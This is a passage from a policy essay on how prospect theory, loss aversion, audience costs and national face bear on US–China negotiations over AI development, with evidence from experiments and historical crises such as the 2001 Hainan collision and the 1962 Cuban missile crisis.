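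Even that may come too late if a government is counting on the new weapons. *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026) tested whether expectations can act as a reference point. In one experiment, 500 people decided how many rows of blurry Greek text they would transcribe. They had a 50 percent chance of earning 20 cents a row, and otherwise got either $20 or nothing, however much they did. The researchers varied only the odds of getting the $20, which should not affect how much work is worth doing, but it changed how much people offered to do, and more so among the loss-averse. A weapon may therefore feel like a possession once a defence ministry has written it into its plans, so negotiators should try to rule it out before that happens.

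Jervis's and Levy's work also suggests drawing attention to losses that both countries would suffer. An agreement on AI safety looks like a concession if each government compares it with winning the race, but like protection if they compare it with an accident that disables power grids in both countries. Tversky and Kahneman found that people either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether, so officials are more likely to respond to a particular failure that both countries' engineers have studied than to an estimated 2 percent chance of disaster. Framing alone is not enough, however, since in Tan's model a shared danger did not stop either side from rushing.

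### Promises and threats

Jervis inferred from loss aversion that it is easier to deter a state from taking something new than to force it to give up something it has. The political scientist James Davis developed the point in *Threats and Promises* (2000). He argued that threats work best against a state seeking gains, while promises work better with a state that fears losses, because a threat would add to its fears.

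On this view, a government considering an attack because it fears permanent inferiority needs reassurance more than warnings. Sabotage threats of the kind Hendrycks and Khoja recommend also look less promising. The threatened state may already think of its lead in AI as its own, so it would see halting its programme as a loss and might gamble to avoid it.

However, the value function does not support a general rule against threats. Suppose the rising state threatens retaliation that would add 5 to the attacker's losses whether or not the attack succeeded. This lowers the score for attacking from −43.7 to −51.3, so the leader accepts the settlement. The threat works because it removes the chance of losing nothing, which made the gamble attractive. A concession of 5 would raise the score for accepting by slightly less than the threat lowers the score for attacking.

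The danger Davis describes arises if the threat also makes the leader expect a worse peace. If the leader becomes convinced that the rising state is hostile, and that living with the settlement will mean a loss of 36 instead of 30, accepting scores −52.7 and attacking is again the better choice. A threat of retaliation should therefore come with an assurance about what will happen if the other side does not attack, because many threats fail for lack of one. American officials might tell Beijing privately that any attack on a data centre will bring a response, and in the same conversation explain what they will leave alone.

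### How good is the evidence?

The basic findings of prospect theory have replicated well. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri et al., 2020) put 17 of the original questions from 1979 to 4,098 people in 19 countries, with sums adjusted to local incomes. The original results reappeared for 94 percent of the questions. One question closely resembles the leader's choice. People could lose 3,000 for certain or take an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000, and most again took the gamble, although it loses more on average. The effects in the mainland China and Hong Kong samples were closer to their original strength than those in most other samples.

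Three details are less encouraging for this use of the theory. About three quarters of the effects were weaker than in 1979. The least reliable was the reflection effect, the switch from caution over gains to gambling over losses, and the gamble in the example depends on it. It reappeared in 73 percent of the tests across countries, while the other five effects reappeared everywhere. The tests also used imaginary money.

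Loss aversion has a different weakness, which is that it is well supported on average but varies greatly between individuals. In the published version of their meta-analysis, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and put the mean coefficient at 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true figure lies between 1.82 and 2.10. That is a far better basis than 25 students, and it changes little in the example, where attacking after the leader has adapted would score about −12 instead of −15. But Campos-Mercade and colleagues classed about a quarter of their 1,524 subjects as gain-seeking, meaning that they weighed gains more heavily than losses. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,000 people chosen to represent the American public, with real money at stake, and found that around half would accept gambles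 that would lose them money on average. Experts had predicted that 70 to 90 percent of people would be loss-averse.

This affects the remedy more than the diagnosis. A leader who weighs gains as heavily as losses can still be drawn into the original gamble, because the loss-aversion coefficient cancels out of that choice. But waiting for such a leader to get used to the settlement does little good. With a coefficient below about 0.9, the leader would attack even after adapting fully, because the appeal of winning back 30 would outweigh the fear of losing another 34. Chapman and colleagues found loss aversion more common among people of high cognitive ability, which may be mildly reassuring about senior officials. But they also found that loss-tolerant people were more likely to report recent gambling, and politics may attract people with a taste for risk.

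In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave serving members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel a well-known problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. Some members read the options described as lives saved, and others read the same options described as deaths. Among the 154 members covered in the *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, 41 percent chose the risky programme when the wording was about lives saved and 80 percent when it was about deaths. Among 1,557 citizens, the figures were 36 and 71 percent. The difference was smaller and statistically unclear among the Israeli members, but only 29 of them took part.

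In another test, politicians and citizens considered a government loan scheme that had returned less than its $500 million cost. Officials wanted $100 million more to recover the rest. Of 382 politicians, 84 percent agreed to pay, compared with 71 percent of citizens. Setting the decision a month before an election, with reporters asking questions, made no clear difference. If leaders treat spending on AI in the same way, a government that has spent heavily on an AI race it is losing may be especially reluctant to settle. In 67 percent of cases, politicians also chose whichever of two economic plans was presented as existing policy. Negotiators could therefore reasonably present a new AI agreement as an extension of an arrangement the two countries already have.

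Other studies suggest that politicians are somewhat steadier than this. *Do politicians take risks like the rest of us?* (Linde and Vis, 2017) found that Dutch members of parliament departed from expected utility, the standard theory of consistent choice, in the direction prospect theory predicts, but by less than other people. *How politicians make decisions under risk* (Fatas, Neugebauer and Tamborero, 2007) found elected politicians less willing than students to gamble over losses, although framing still affected them. *In “A League of Their Own?”* (Vis and Stolwijk, 2022) reports an experiment with 211 Dutch local politicians and 260 students. It mainly tested mental shortcuts, such as relying on a stereotype to judge how likely something is, and found the two groups largely alike. The paper also cites a meta-analysis by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer in which experiments on elites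 and on the public usually produced similar effects.

The Dutch members of parliament were less prone than students to exaggerate small probabilities, which weakens the argument for early offers. A government facing a one-in-ten chance of falling behind may not make the students' mistake of giving up too much to insure against a small risk. The rationalist case for early agreement does not depend on that mistake. The evidence on framing carries over best, because it comes from politicians themselves and the effect is large. However, none of the people studied was deciding about war, and none was Chinese.

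### Finding the reference point

Prospect theory can't predict a decision until someone specifies the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that no formal theory of framing was available. Historians can therefore pick the reference point that makes a leader's decision look like an effort to avoid a loss. Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba in 1962 can be described as an attempt to improve the nuclear balance or as an attempt to avoid losing an ally. If the theory can accommodate both accounts, the episode is poor evidence for it.

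The same freedom makes forecasts unreliable. In AI, Beijing might compare an offer with its present share of the world's computing power, with the parity it expects to reach, or with what it thinks a great power deserves. Higher hopes don't always make a leader more reckless. Suppose the leader in the example had been counting on a gain of 20. The settlement is now 50 short of that, and even a successful attack would leave the leader 20 short. Accepting scores −70.4 and attacking −71.2, so the leader accepts. The gamble appealed most when victory would have erased the whole loss. An adviser who misjudged the reference point in either direction would predict the wrong choice.

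In the laboratory, researchers can set the reference point before they observe the choice, as Campos-Mercade and colleagues did with expectations. They still found behaviour that expectations alone could not explain, and they suggest that the status quo and limits on attention may also matter. Intelligence analysts can adapt this method. Before an offer goes out, they can write down two or three reference points that the rival's budgets, plans and internal speeches support, along with the reaction they would expect from each. They could then compare these predictions with what happens, and stop using reference points that repeatedly lead to wrong predictions.

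People within a government may also have different reference points. Finance officials may compare a deal with last year's trade figures, while a general compares it with the weapons expected next year. Debate among them could reveal that a gamble is reckless, or it could let the most frightened faction set the terms. The study of American trade disputes suggests that loss aversion can still influence policy after such debate, at least in trade. Where a few people decide, as in Beijing, individual psychology probably matters more, and outsiders know less about it.

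Leaders also have personal positions to protect. Linde and Vis found that the reference point of Dutch politicians depended more on votes than on policy. Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, but a settlement could damage their standing within the party. An offer that protects China's data centres may still look like a loss to the official who has to defend it, partly because that official could lose face.

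### Can an outsider change how a rival sees an offer?

An American negotiator cannot control how an offer is framed the way a researcher can in an experiment, where nobody disputes the wording. Chinese officials will translate the offer into their own terms, hawks in both capitals will call it a surrender, and people will suspect hidden drawbacks because it comes from a rival. Officials may also resent an obvious attempt to manage their feelings. If they conclude that Washington chose gentle words to hide harsh terms, they will trust its next promise less.

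Washington has much more control over its own conduct. It decides when to make an offer, whether to take away something China already has, and whether to announce five restrictions in a year or one. A neutral government could propose a text so that neither side has to accept the other's. American officials can also draft the agreement in the words their Chinese counterparts already use to describe their interests, which is easier than persuading them to adopt new ones.

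If the rival's leader keeps comparing every outcome with the old position, better terms can still make a settlement acceptable. In the example, that leader will accept a sure loss of about 29, but not 30. The loss from settling has to be about 9 percent smaller than the average loss from attacking, or about 18 percent smaller after accounting for how the leader treats probabilities. If leaders resemble Tversky and Kahneman's students, successful framing would spare the rising state roughly that much in concessions. That benefit is worth having, but a government that can't be sure its wording will work would be wise to offer the extra concession as well.

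## Letting the rival keep face

A leader can refuse a settlement they believe is better than war because of how accepting it would look. Prospect theory describes how heavily people weigh losses but not what they count as a loss, so it cannot explain this refusal alone. If leaders cared only about territory, wealth and weapons, they would not count a public insult as a loss. Advice about face therefore also depends on the claim that leaders fear losing standing itself.

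The claim comes from research on honour, status and humiliation. Barry O'Neill has studied how insults lead to war. In 1870, for example, Bismarck edited a report of a meeting between the Prussian king and the French ambassador to make it sound insulting, and France declared war. Joslyn Barnhart links France's humiliating defeat in that war to its later conquests in Africa. Jonathan Renshon has found that states start more disputes when others grant them less status than their power would lead them to expect.

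*National Humiliation and International Conflict* (Masterson, 2020) explains why historical cases cannot settle whether humiliation leads countries to fight. Leaders may talk about humiliation to justify a war they already wanted, and an event that humiliates a country, such as losing territory, also gives it other reasons to fight.

### The price of yielding in public

A rationalist can explain why leaders protect their standing without treating emotion as the cause. A leader who visibly gives in loses support at home (audience costs), and foreign governments learn that pressure works, so they apply more of it next time. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) call this calculated concern "reputation" in *Coercion and Provocation*, and call the emotional and cultural concern "honour". They doubt that anyone can yet separate the two in practice, because a government that wants a reputation for never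 yielding has reason to encourage a culture of honour.

Suppose that accepting the guarantee in the bargaining example publicly, under threat, harms the declining state by the equivalent of 0.5 through lost support and future pressure. To match war, the guarantee must now be worth 4.5 instead of 4, or 0.45 a year. The rising state would still do better than in a war, keeping 5.5 instead of 4. But the two states together gain only 2 by avoiding war. If the harm from the humiliation exceeds 2, no division will satisfy both, so more generous terms can't produce a settlement, though wording that removes the humiliation still can.

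### Does pressure make people more willing to fight?

Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang tested this in February 2016 on 1,761 Americans recruited online. Everyone read about a tense dispute between the United States and China over American military access to the East China Sea. Among those who read only this, 40 percent were willing to use force to assert the American claim, compared with 64 percent of those who also read that China had shot down an American plane and killed the pilot. Reading about the attack also raised the share who would accept at least a low risk of war from 42 to 58 percent, even though it made people expect more American deaths.

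An attack can be a good reason to stand firm if it shows that the opponent is more aggressive than people thought. To rule this out, the researchers had two other groups read about a Chinese pilot flying dangerously close to an American plane. In one version the planes nearly collided, and in the other they collided and the American pilot died. The outcomes differed only by chance, and both groups judged China's intentions much the same. Even so, 46 percent supported force after the near miss and 58 percent after the collision.

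A fifth group read that an American pilot had died in a storm during a routine exercise in the same area. This had no clear effect on how far people would go. Losing a pilot and a plane is the same loss whether a storm or a rival causes it, so loss aversion cannot account for the difference. People who read about the attack or the collision also gave more weight to punishing China and honouring the pilot, which supports the honour explanation. The evidence that they were thinking about America's reputation was weaker.

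In the historical cases that Dafoe and colleagues reviewed, incidents provoked more anger when they were public, explicit, intentional and insulting, and especially when somebody died. A secret cyberattack that ruined a training run might therefore provoke less anger than an explosion that killed workers at a data centre. An announced policy of sabotaging a rival's AI projects, as in mutual assured AI malfunction, would be public and explicit.

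Masterson tested humiliation itself by asking 804 Americans in the spring of 2018 to write about a time when someone had humiliated them, a time when they had felt ashamed, or their last trip to the grocery store. They then read that one country had invaded a smaller neighbour, and that American intervention would be very costly or not very costly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning of high costs lowered support for intervention by 0.079 across the whole sample. Humiliation raised support by 0.076 when the costs were high, almost enough to cancel that effect. It made no clear difference when the costs were low, and shame made no clear difference in either case.

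In a second experiment, 196 people played a game for money in pairs. Each player chose whether to attack, and both received $6 if neither did. In one version, attacking first earned only $5, so players had no reason to start a fight. In the other, it earned $7. Humiliation made people more likely to attack only in the $5 version, and by a few percentage points at most.

If humiliation has the same effect on governments, it makes war look better as well as peace look worse. A declining state that ignored its cost of fighting, which is 1 in the bargaining example, would value war at 5 instead of 4. The smallest guarantee it would accept would rise from 0.4 to 0.5 a year, even if accepting it caused no embarrassment. Embarrassment equivalent to a loss of 0.5 would raise that minimum further, to 0.55, close to the 0.6 at which the rising state would rather fight.

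Masterson also tested whether humiliation works by making people worry about status, and found no support for this. Telling people that America's world status was at stake didn't change their views either. An adviser can therefore be more confident in avoiding insults than in offering a rival a symbol of rank, such as the chair of an AI summit, in exchange for a real concession.

The essays were about private humiliations unrelated to the war in the story. Masterson chose this design to separate the emotion from everything else that comes with an international defeat, but it doesn't show how strongly a national humiliation would affect a cabinet. Masterson also tried to repeat the survey in China, but the attempts failed because questions about hypothetical crises, which researchers could still ask there in 2016, had become too politically sensitive.

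### National humiliation in China and the United States

These subjects were Americans, though people often discuss face as if it were peculiar to China. China does have an unusually prominent memory of humiliation. Its official history describes a "century of humiliation" by foreign powers, from the First Opium War in 1839 to the Communist victory in 1949. In the early 1990s, the government began a Patriotic Education Campaign that spread this history through schools and the media. Chinese leaders can feel the humiliation themselves. Masterson recounts on the JOP Blog that after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin told colleagues he had been too angry to speak.

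Masterson argues, from a study of parties in China and India, that politicians promote stories of national humiliation when they can blame their opponents and escape blame themselves. The stories can then spread without the politicians' help. In *Catching Fire*, Masterson (2024) used more than 1.6 billion Chinese social media posts and found that when people posted about national humiliation, their followers became more likely to do the same and to write about using military force.

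American leaders have been just as afraid of public retreat. In 1965 John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, drafted a memorandum that weighted America's aims in Vietnam: 70 percent to avoid a humiliating defeat, 20 percent to keep territory out of Chinese hands, and 10 percent to give the South Vietnamese a better life. He explained the first aim as protecting America's reputation as a guarantor, a motive that fits rationalist theory. President Nixon later justified bombing Cambodia by insisting that the United States would not be humiliated.

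The two countries may be sensitive about different things. Kai Quek and two colleagues ran parallel surveys and found that Chinese national pride tends to rest on material achievements and American pride on ideals, according to a summary of Quek's research on HKU's *Faculty members* page. If so, a public defeat in technology might hurt more in China, and an admission of wrongdoing more in the United States.

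### What would let Chinese leaders back down

*Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston 2017) reports a 2015 survey of Chinese citizens about a hypothetical territorial crisis with Japan. The survey compared approval of a leader who simply made concessions with approval of one who gave a reason or offered an alternative. Approval was higher when the leader promised economic sanctions instead of force, appealed to China's identity as a peaceful country, mentioned the harm a conflict would do to China's development, or accepted mediation by the United Nations. But when the leader backed down in response to American military threats, approval was lower than for an unexplained concession, especially among nationalists and hawks.

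American pressure could thus make a concession harder for Beijing even if it made the concession more sensible. But *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* found that Western military actions after Russia's invasion reduced Chinese support for an outright invasion of Taiwan, though not for milder military pressure on the island. These actions may have had a different effect from direct pressure on China because they were aimed at Russia, so Chinese respondents could learn how much harm a war might do without feeling that anyone was giving China orders.

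What leaders say beforehand also affects how easily they can retreat. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe 2019) reports two survey experiments in China. Citizens disapproved more of inaction if their government had explicitly threatened force. They approved of vague threats, even when no action followed. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues 2022) found that Chinese leaders who denounce a foreign provocation face more disapproval if they then fail to act tough.

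More recent polling suggests that the Chinese public cares about reciprocity. *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won't retreat from US trade war* (The Star, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,506 mainland adults conducted between late October 2025 and early January 2026. The researchers described respondents as "ready to deal but not back down" on trade with the United States. Respondents also wanted Washington to treat China as an equal. *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors* (China Pulse, 2026) reports that a plurality supported negotiating over China's claims in the South China Sea if the Philippines reduced its military cooperation with the United States.

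All these surveys are about the audience a Chinese leader would face. They can show that a concession need not be unpopular and which explanations would help, but not how much disapproval Xi Jinping would accept to avoid a war or how far it could weaken him. The respondents also risked nothing by sounding tough.

Beijing has considerable power over this audience. In experiments by Quek and Samuel Chan, the government's own arguments for restraint made Chinese citizens more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, even when their feelings did not change. The arguments worked less well on the most patriotic. Beijing also has a reason to exaggerate how far the public limits it, since a government that seems unable to compromise may get better terms. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* notes that Chinese officials often say popular nationalism limits their options, even though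 the party has extensive means of controlling opinion. Washington should therefore treat public anger in China as a real problem for Chinese leaders, but one they can partly manage.

### The letter that both sides could accept

On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided off the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot, Wang Wei. The damaged American plane landed at a military base on the island, and China detained its 24 crew members. Beijing demanded an apology and an end to American surveillance flights along its coast. On 4 April, the White House spokesman said that the United States "did nothing wrong" (*White House Report on China, Wednesday, April 4, 2001* (2001)).

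Darryl Johnson, a State Department official who helped manage the crisis, describes it in ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016). Secretary of State Colin Powell insisted from the start on calling the collision an "accident" instead of an "incident", because China had not meant to bring down the plane. This gave Americans less reason to feel attacked. The ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, declined an offer to send an aircraft carrier because he feared it would prolong the standoff.

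*Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* (Tang 2009) gives the Chinese foreign minister's account. The Americans went through six drafts of a letter. The first expressed only "concern" about the pilot. In the second, they offered regret to his family but refused to apologise for the accident. They said the third was final, but revised it after China rejected it. The fourth set a date for the plane's return, and China objected to Washington setting conditions. The fifth dropped the date and added the words "very sorry".

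In the final version, Prueher's *Letter from Ambassador Prueher to Chinese Minister of Foreign Affairs Tang* (2001), the United States said it was "very sorry" for the loss suffered by the Chinese people and Wang's family, and "very sorry" that the plane had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance. It did not accept blame for the collision and said the full picture was still unclear. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Very Sorry’ Proves to Be Key Phrase*, the word "very" let Beijing translate the phrase as an apology. Tang used a Chinese expression that can mean deep regret or deep apology, and told readers that China had forced the United States to apologise. Johnson maintained that the United States had not apologised.

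The two officials even remembered the second "very sorry" differently, and the letter's wording is loose enough to allow both versions. Tang recalled regret for an unauthorised intrusion into Chinese territory, while Johnson recalled regret that the Chinese base had not received a distress call.

The letter was much more specific about what would happen next. The two governments would meet on 18 April to discuss the causes of the collision, ways to avoid others and the return of the plane. The United States acknowledged that China would bring up US surveillance flights at the meeting, but did not promise to stop them. The crew went home on 12 April, and the flights resumed soon afterwards. The Honolulu Star-Bulletin (2001) reported that Sandy Berger, President Clinton's former national security adviser, called the result honourable and said it also let the Chinese "save some face".

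Private talks helped. Johnson invited He Yafei, the deputy head of the Chinese embassy, to a meeting without notetakers. He Yafei blamed the United States and brought up the Belgrade bombing and Western insults since the Opium Wars. Johnson lost patience, but then suggested that both governments could present a settlement within a week as an early success. This gave Chinese officials a reason to settle that didn't depend on admitting fault.

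### The missiles in Turkey

The 1962 settlement of the Cuban missile crisis let Kennedy keep face much better than Khrushchev. Khrushchev publicly agreed to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba, and Kennedy publicly pledged not to invade the island. Kennedy's brother Robert also privately told the Soviet ambassador that American Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey within four or five months, but that the Soviet government must not mention this. When Moscow tried to put the understanding in writing, Robert Kennedy returned the letter. The Jupiters were gone by April 1963, and the arrangement stayed secret for years.

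Secrecy spared Kennedy from seeming to trade away an ally's protection under threat, but it also kept Khrushchev from showing what he had obtained. He could claim to have saved Cuba from invasion, but most of the world thought he had simply yielded, and Chinese leaders accused him of capitulating. His colleagues held the episode against him when they removed him from power in 1964. Masterson reports Barnhart's view that humiliation over Cuba may have contributed to the Soviet decision to seek nuclear parity with the United States. The Soviet Union also had military reasons to seek parity, so the case shows at most that a humiliating settlement can add to later competition.

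Kennedy did take some care over Khrushchev's standing. According to Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, he told officials not to claim a victory. On the most dangerous day, Soviet forces shot down an American plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. As Dafoe and colleagues recount, Kennedy resisted pressure from his commanders to strike back and offered a deal instead. His secretary of state, Dean Rusk, later said that Kennedy had also arranged for the UN Secretary-General to propose exchanging the two sets of missiles if the private offer failed, so that Washington could accept a proposal from the United Nations instead of one from Moscow.

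A secret concession therefore saves face only for the leader who makes it, so the leader who receives it also needs something to show in public. Khrushchev's public gain was a US promise not to invade Cuba, which Washington denied planning to do. The promise impressed few people outside Cuba, and some Cubans were also unimpressed.

### Designing a settlement for an AI crisis

Suppose American intelligence finds that a Chinese laboratory is about to start a training run that Washington considers intolerably dangerous, and Washington wants Beijing to postpone it. Washington should raise the matter privately first, because a public ultimatum would make postponement look like surrender to an American threat. In Quek and Johnston's experiment, that was the only explanation that made a concession less popular. Shuhei Kurizaki has modelled why a secret threat can succeed where a public one would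 fail.

A private warning has to reach someone who can act on it. In 2001 nobody at the Chinese Foreign Ministry was available on the Sunday morning of the collision. The ministry promised access to the crew, but the military delayed it, and Johnson found that the process almost stopped when Jiang left for Latin America. The Chinese embassy in Washington often knew less than the Americans did. The two governments should agree in advance who will receive a warning and who will stand in for the leader when he is away.

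The pause should be reciprocal. The United States might postpone a comparable run of its own, or admit the same outside inspectors to one of its laboratories. A neutral government or a UN scientific panel could propose both measures. Washington and Beijing could then announce their parts on the same day, each presenting its part as its own safety decision. The American part has to be real, because if Washington merely cancelled a run it had never planned, Chinese officials would notice and, like Khrushchev, would have difficulty showing that they had gained anything.

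The negotiators should also agree on what each government will say afterwards. In an experiment during the US–China trade war, Quek and John Koo found that Beijing could reduce public disapproval of backing down by presenting its decision as a win. But American claims to have won could undo this, even when the United States had backed down. An American president who boasted about a Chinese pause could therefore make it harder for Beijing to continue the pause. However, a study of Japanese opinion by Quek and two colleagues found that ways of softening a retreat helped a leader at home, but generally did not repair the damage to their reputation abroad.

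As in the 2001 letter, the text can be vague about the past, so that each government can give its own account of why the run was dangerous and who asked for the pause. But it should be exact about what each side must do, including how many chips will stay idle and until when. If the two governments interpret those terms differently, one will eventually accuse the other of cheating, and the ambiguity will cause a second crisis.

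Washington must expect leaks. During the 2001 crisis, Johnson briefed about 35 senators on the talks in a secure room, where the chairman, John Warner, repeatedly warned everyone to keep them secret. Within minutes, Powell heard that Warner was on the radio discussing the negotiations. An adviser should write the private offer so that both leaders could survive its publication, and prepare a statement in case it leaks. Negotiating quickly also leaves less time for a leak or for anger to spread online.

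### Does protecting face reward bluster?

A government that gets soothing words whenever it sounds offended may learn to sound offended more often. The 2001 negotiations give this worry some support. China rejected a draft that the Americans had called final and received a better one, a result Tang's memoir attributes to firmness and struggle. Public anger can also bring a government more than soothing words. In *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, Chubb (2026) argues that a wave of online nationalism helped China deter the Philippines from resisting its seizure of Scarborough Shoal in 2012.

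But tough talk does not always mean that a government will fight. Tønnesson (2023), in *When and How China De-escalates in Crises*, argues that over three decades China has tended to use heavy rhetoric but back down when it risked a major conflict, and to advance where it expected little resistance. Weiss and Dafoe's findings suggest that it can do this because the Chinese public likes vague threats and does not insist that leaders carry them out. Washington need not respond to most of this talk. It should take more notice of an explicit threat or an official accusation of provocation, because Chinese leaders would then face more public disapproval if they did nothing. The risk of disapproval also discourages them from using such language merely to extract concessions.

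The best protection against bluster is to be flexible about wording while holding firm on policy. In 2001 China got a phrase it could call an apology, and the United States got its crew back and continued its surveillance flights. If a rival learns that shouting gets it better wording but never changes the terms, it has learned little of value. Washington should decide before talks begin how far it can go in its wording, and call a draft final only if it means it. In private, it can be blunt about what it will not accept.

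A face-saving statement can sometimes concede a point of policy. An apology for the surveillance flight would have implied that such flights were wrong and weakened the American claim to a right to continue them. A similar problem would arise if China caught American software spying on one of its AI laboratories. Washington could express regret for damage to a hospital that shared the laboratory's power supply without conceding that all such espionage was illegitimate. If Beijing insisted on that concession, it would be asking for a change in American intelligence policy, and Washington should negotiate over it as a policy change.

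## Choosing when the two sets of advice conflict

In a crisis over AI, Washington could not know whether Chinese leaders were calculating calmly or gambling to escape a loss, and the two possibilities sometimes call for opposite policies. An adviser can start with the measures that are worth taking in either case.

### What both theories support

Both theories favour a slow shift in power. In the bargaining example, the declining state attacks because its chance of winning a war falls from 0.5 to 0.2 within a year. If it instead falls by 0.05 a year for six years, the rising state can keep the peace by offering 0.85 of the unit in the first year and 0.05 less in each of the next five. The declining state ends up just as weak but never loses enough in one year to make fighting the better choice.

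Prospect theory leads to the same advice, although three separate losses of 10 score worse in total than one loss of 30. Whether a leader goes to war depends on how the options compare at a particular decision, not on the total. A certain loss of 10 scores −17.1 and attacking scores −43.7, so a leader who considers only the next step will accept the loss. The advantage of smaller steps disappears if the leader foresees all three and treats them as a single loss of 30. Washington could slow the shift without slowing research, for example by putting AI-enabled weapons into service in stages.

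Both theories also support talking early, while neither side knows who will lead and a loss still seems unlikely. Patell and Guest add that regular talks would let Washington find out whether Beijing believes American commitments and whether it is considering preventive action. Repeating assurances also gives some evidence that American aims have not changed.

Surprise deployments are dangerous under both theories. A weapon that appears without warning forces a rational rival to revise its forecasts all at once and gives a loss-averse rival no time to adjust. A government can announce that a system is coming, and roughly what it is for, without revealing how it works.

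A cooperative public tone helps too, and it is better evidence of good intentions than it seems. Yoder and Spaniel (2022) argue in *Costly Concealment* that a government planning to exploit a rival has to discuss and prepare its plans, and outsiders may overhear. It can reduce that risk by telling fewer people and monitoring them closely, but its plans will then be worse. If secrets are hard to keep, the absence of hostile talk is therefore some evidence of what a government intends. American restraint in language should be more informative than Chinese restraint, because Washington leaks more. Neither reveals much about weapons programmes that only a handful of officials know about.

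### Public promises and private concessions

Audience costs make a public promise harder to break, but they also make it harder for a rival to make concessions publicly. An agreement usually contains promises from one side and concessions from the other, so an adviser has to decide how much of it to negotiate in public.

*Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki, 2007) modelled a crisis in which both leaders have an audience at home. A leader who receives a private threat has more reason to think it is a bluff, but can also back down without that audience seeing. Kurizaki found that a private threat can therefore be as compelling as a fully credible public one.

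An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a leader would lose 3 by yielding and 10 by defying a threat that the other side then carried out. The leader sees a 0.9 chance that the other side would carry out a public threat and a 0.6 chance for a private one, so defiance would lose 9 on average after the public threat and 6 after the private one. If humiliation adds 3 to the loss from yielding in public, yielding would lose 6 after the public threat and 3 after the private one, which is better than defiance by 3 in both cases. If humiliation added 7 instead, the leader would defy the public threat but still yield to the private one.

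Kurizaki's historical example is the US–British dispute over the border between Alaska and Canada. In 1903 President Theodore Roosevelt let British ministers know privately that he would impose the border the United States claimed by force if arbitration failed. The British judge on the tribunal then sided with the Americans on most points, and the British government could present the outcome as a legal ruling.

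Private threats can be credible. Trager (2010) points out in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that a government that threatens another risks damaging the whole relationship, so one that cares little about the issue has reason not to threaten. The argument is weaker when relations are already so bad that a threat could do little further damage.

Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, tested these ideas on more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963. Private Soviet and East German statements affected the White House's view of Soviet resolve more than public ones did, partly because public statements were so numerous and mixed. An American monitoring service recorded over 10,700 Soviet items on Berlin alone, many meant for other audiences. Material actions mattered more than either kind of statement.

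Even a dramatic public action can be misread. In October 1973, during the Arab–Israeli war, the Nixon administration put American forces on high alert to show resolve. Many Soviet leaders concluded that the alert was meant to distract from the Watergate scandal. Katagiri and Min credit private communication with ending the standoff.

Other evidence slightly favours publicity. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023), a survey experiment on Americans, found that public and private threats both signalled resolve, public ones slightly more. The Berlin documents are better evidence of how officials react, but they come from one crisis and mostly concern threats, whereas an AI agreement would depend more on reassurance.

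Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, explains how a secret reassurance can be credible. When a leader who faces strong opposition at home makes a private promise to an enemy, the enemy can cause that leader serious trouble by revealing it. By accepting this risk, the leader shows that the promise is sincere. Yarhi-Milo applies the argument to President Nixon's secret assurances to China's leaders in 1972 and to the secret talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization that led to the first Oslo agreement in 1993.

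An American president who privately promised not to sabotage Chinese AI laboratories would give Beijing similar leverage, because many members of Congress would be furious if Beijing revealed the promise. Patell and Guest, however, treat private assurances as cheap talk, especially when the stakes are so high. Both arguments have some force. Fear of exposure can bind a president for a few years, which may be enough to get through a crisis. But it does not bind a successor, and it may not deter a government that has gained a decisive strategic advantage. A Chinese leader with less open opposition would also have less to fear from exposure, so Washington would have less reason to trust his secret promises.

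The best compromise is usually to negotiate in private and announce the result jointly. According to a report on a diplomacy event at Tufts University, early secrecy gives negotiators more room to agree and to discuss taboo subjects, but if it lasts too long, the public may feel deceived, ratification may fail, and either side may leak details to gain an advantage.

Washington can also make it easier for Beijing to accept such a deal publicly. Quek found in experiments that a state can reduce the public disapproval its opponent's leaders face for backing down by issuing a counterthreat, offering reassurance or appealing to shared norms. Reassurance and appeals to norms are safer with China, since Quek and Johnston found that American military threats made a Chinese concession less popular.

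### Proving strength without displaying a rival's weakness

A government that can prove its strength may persuade a rival to settle. In October 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric gave a speech on American military power, which the State Department and President Kennedy had approved. Time's *Our Real Strength* called it the administration's sternest warning yet to the Soviet Union. Gilpatric later told the broadcaster WGBH that officials had begun making it known that the United States was ahead. After the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, they wanted Khrushchev to see that they did not feel weak.

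Soviet leaders already knew that they had fewer long-range missiles. They were more alarmed to learn that the Americans knew it too, because this implied that American satellites had found the launch sites. A year later, Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba. Soviet officials who met American scholars in 1987 said nuclear inferiority had been one of his motives, though they disagreed about how important it was, and none mentioned the speech.

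This is weak evidence for the psychological theory. Missiles are more vulnerable once an enemy knows where they are, so a calculating Soviet government would also have looked for a quick remedy. Still, an American official who announced exactly how far behind Chinese laboratories were would likewise risk embarrassing Beijing and revealing how well American intelligence could see inside them.

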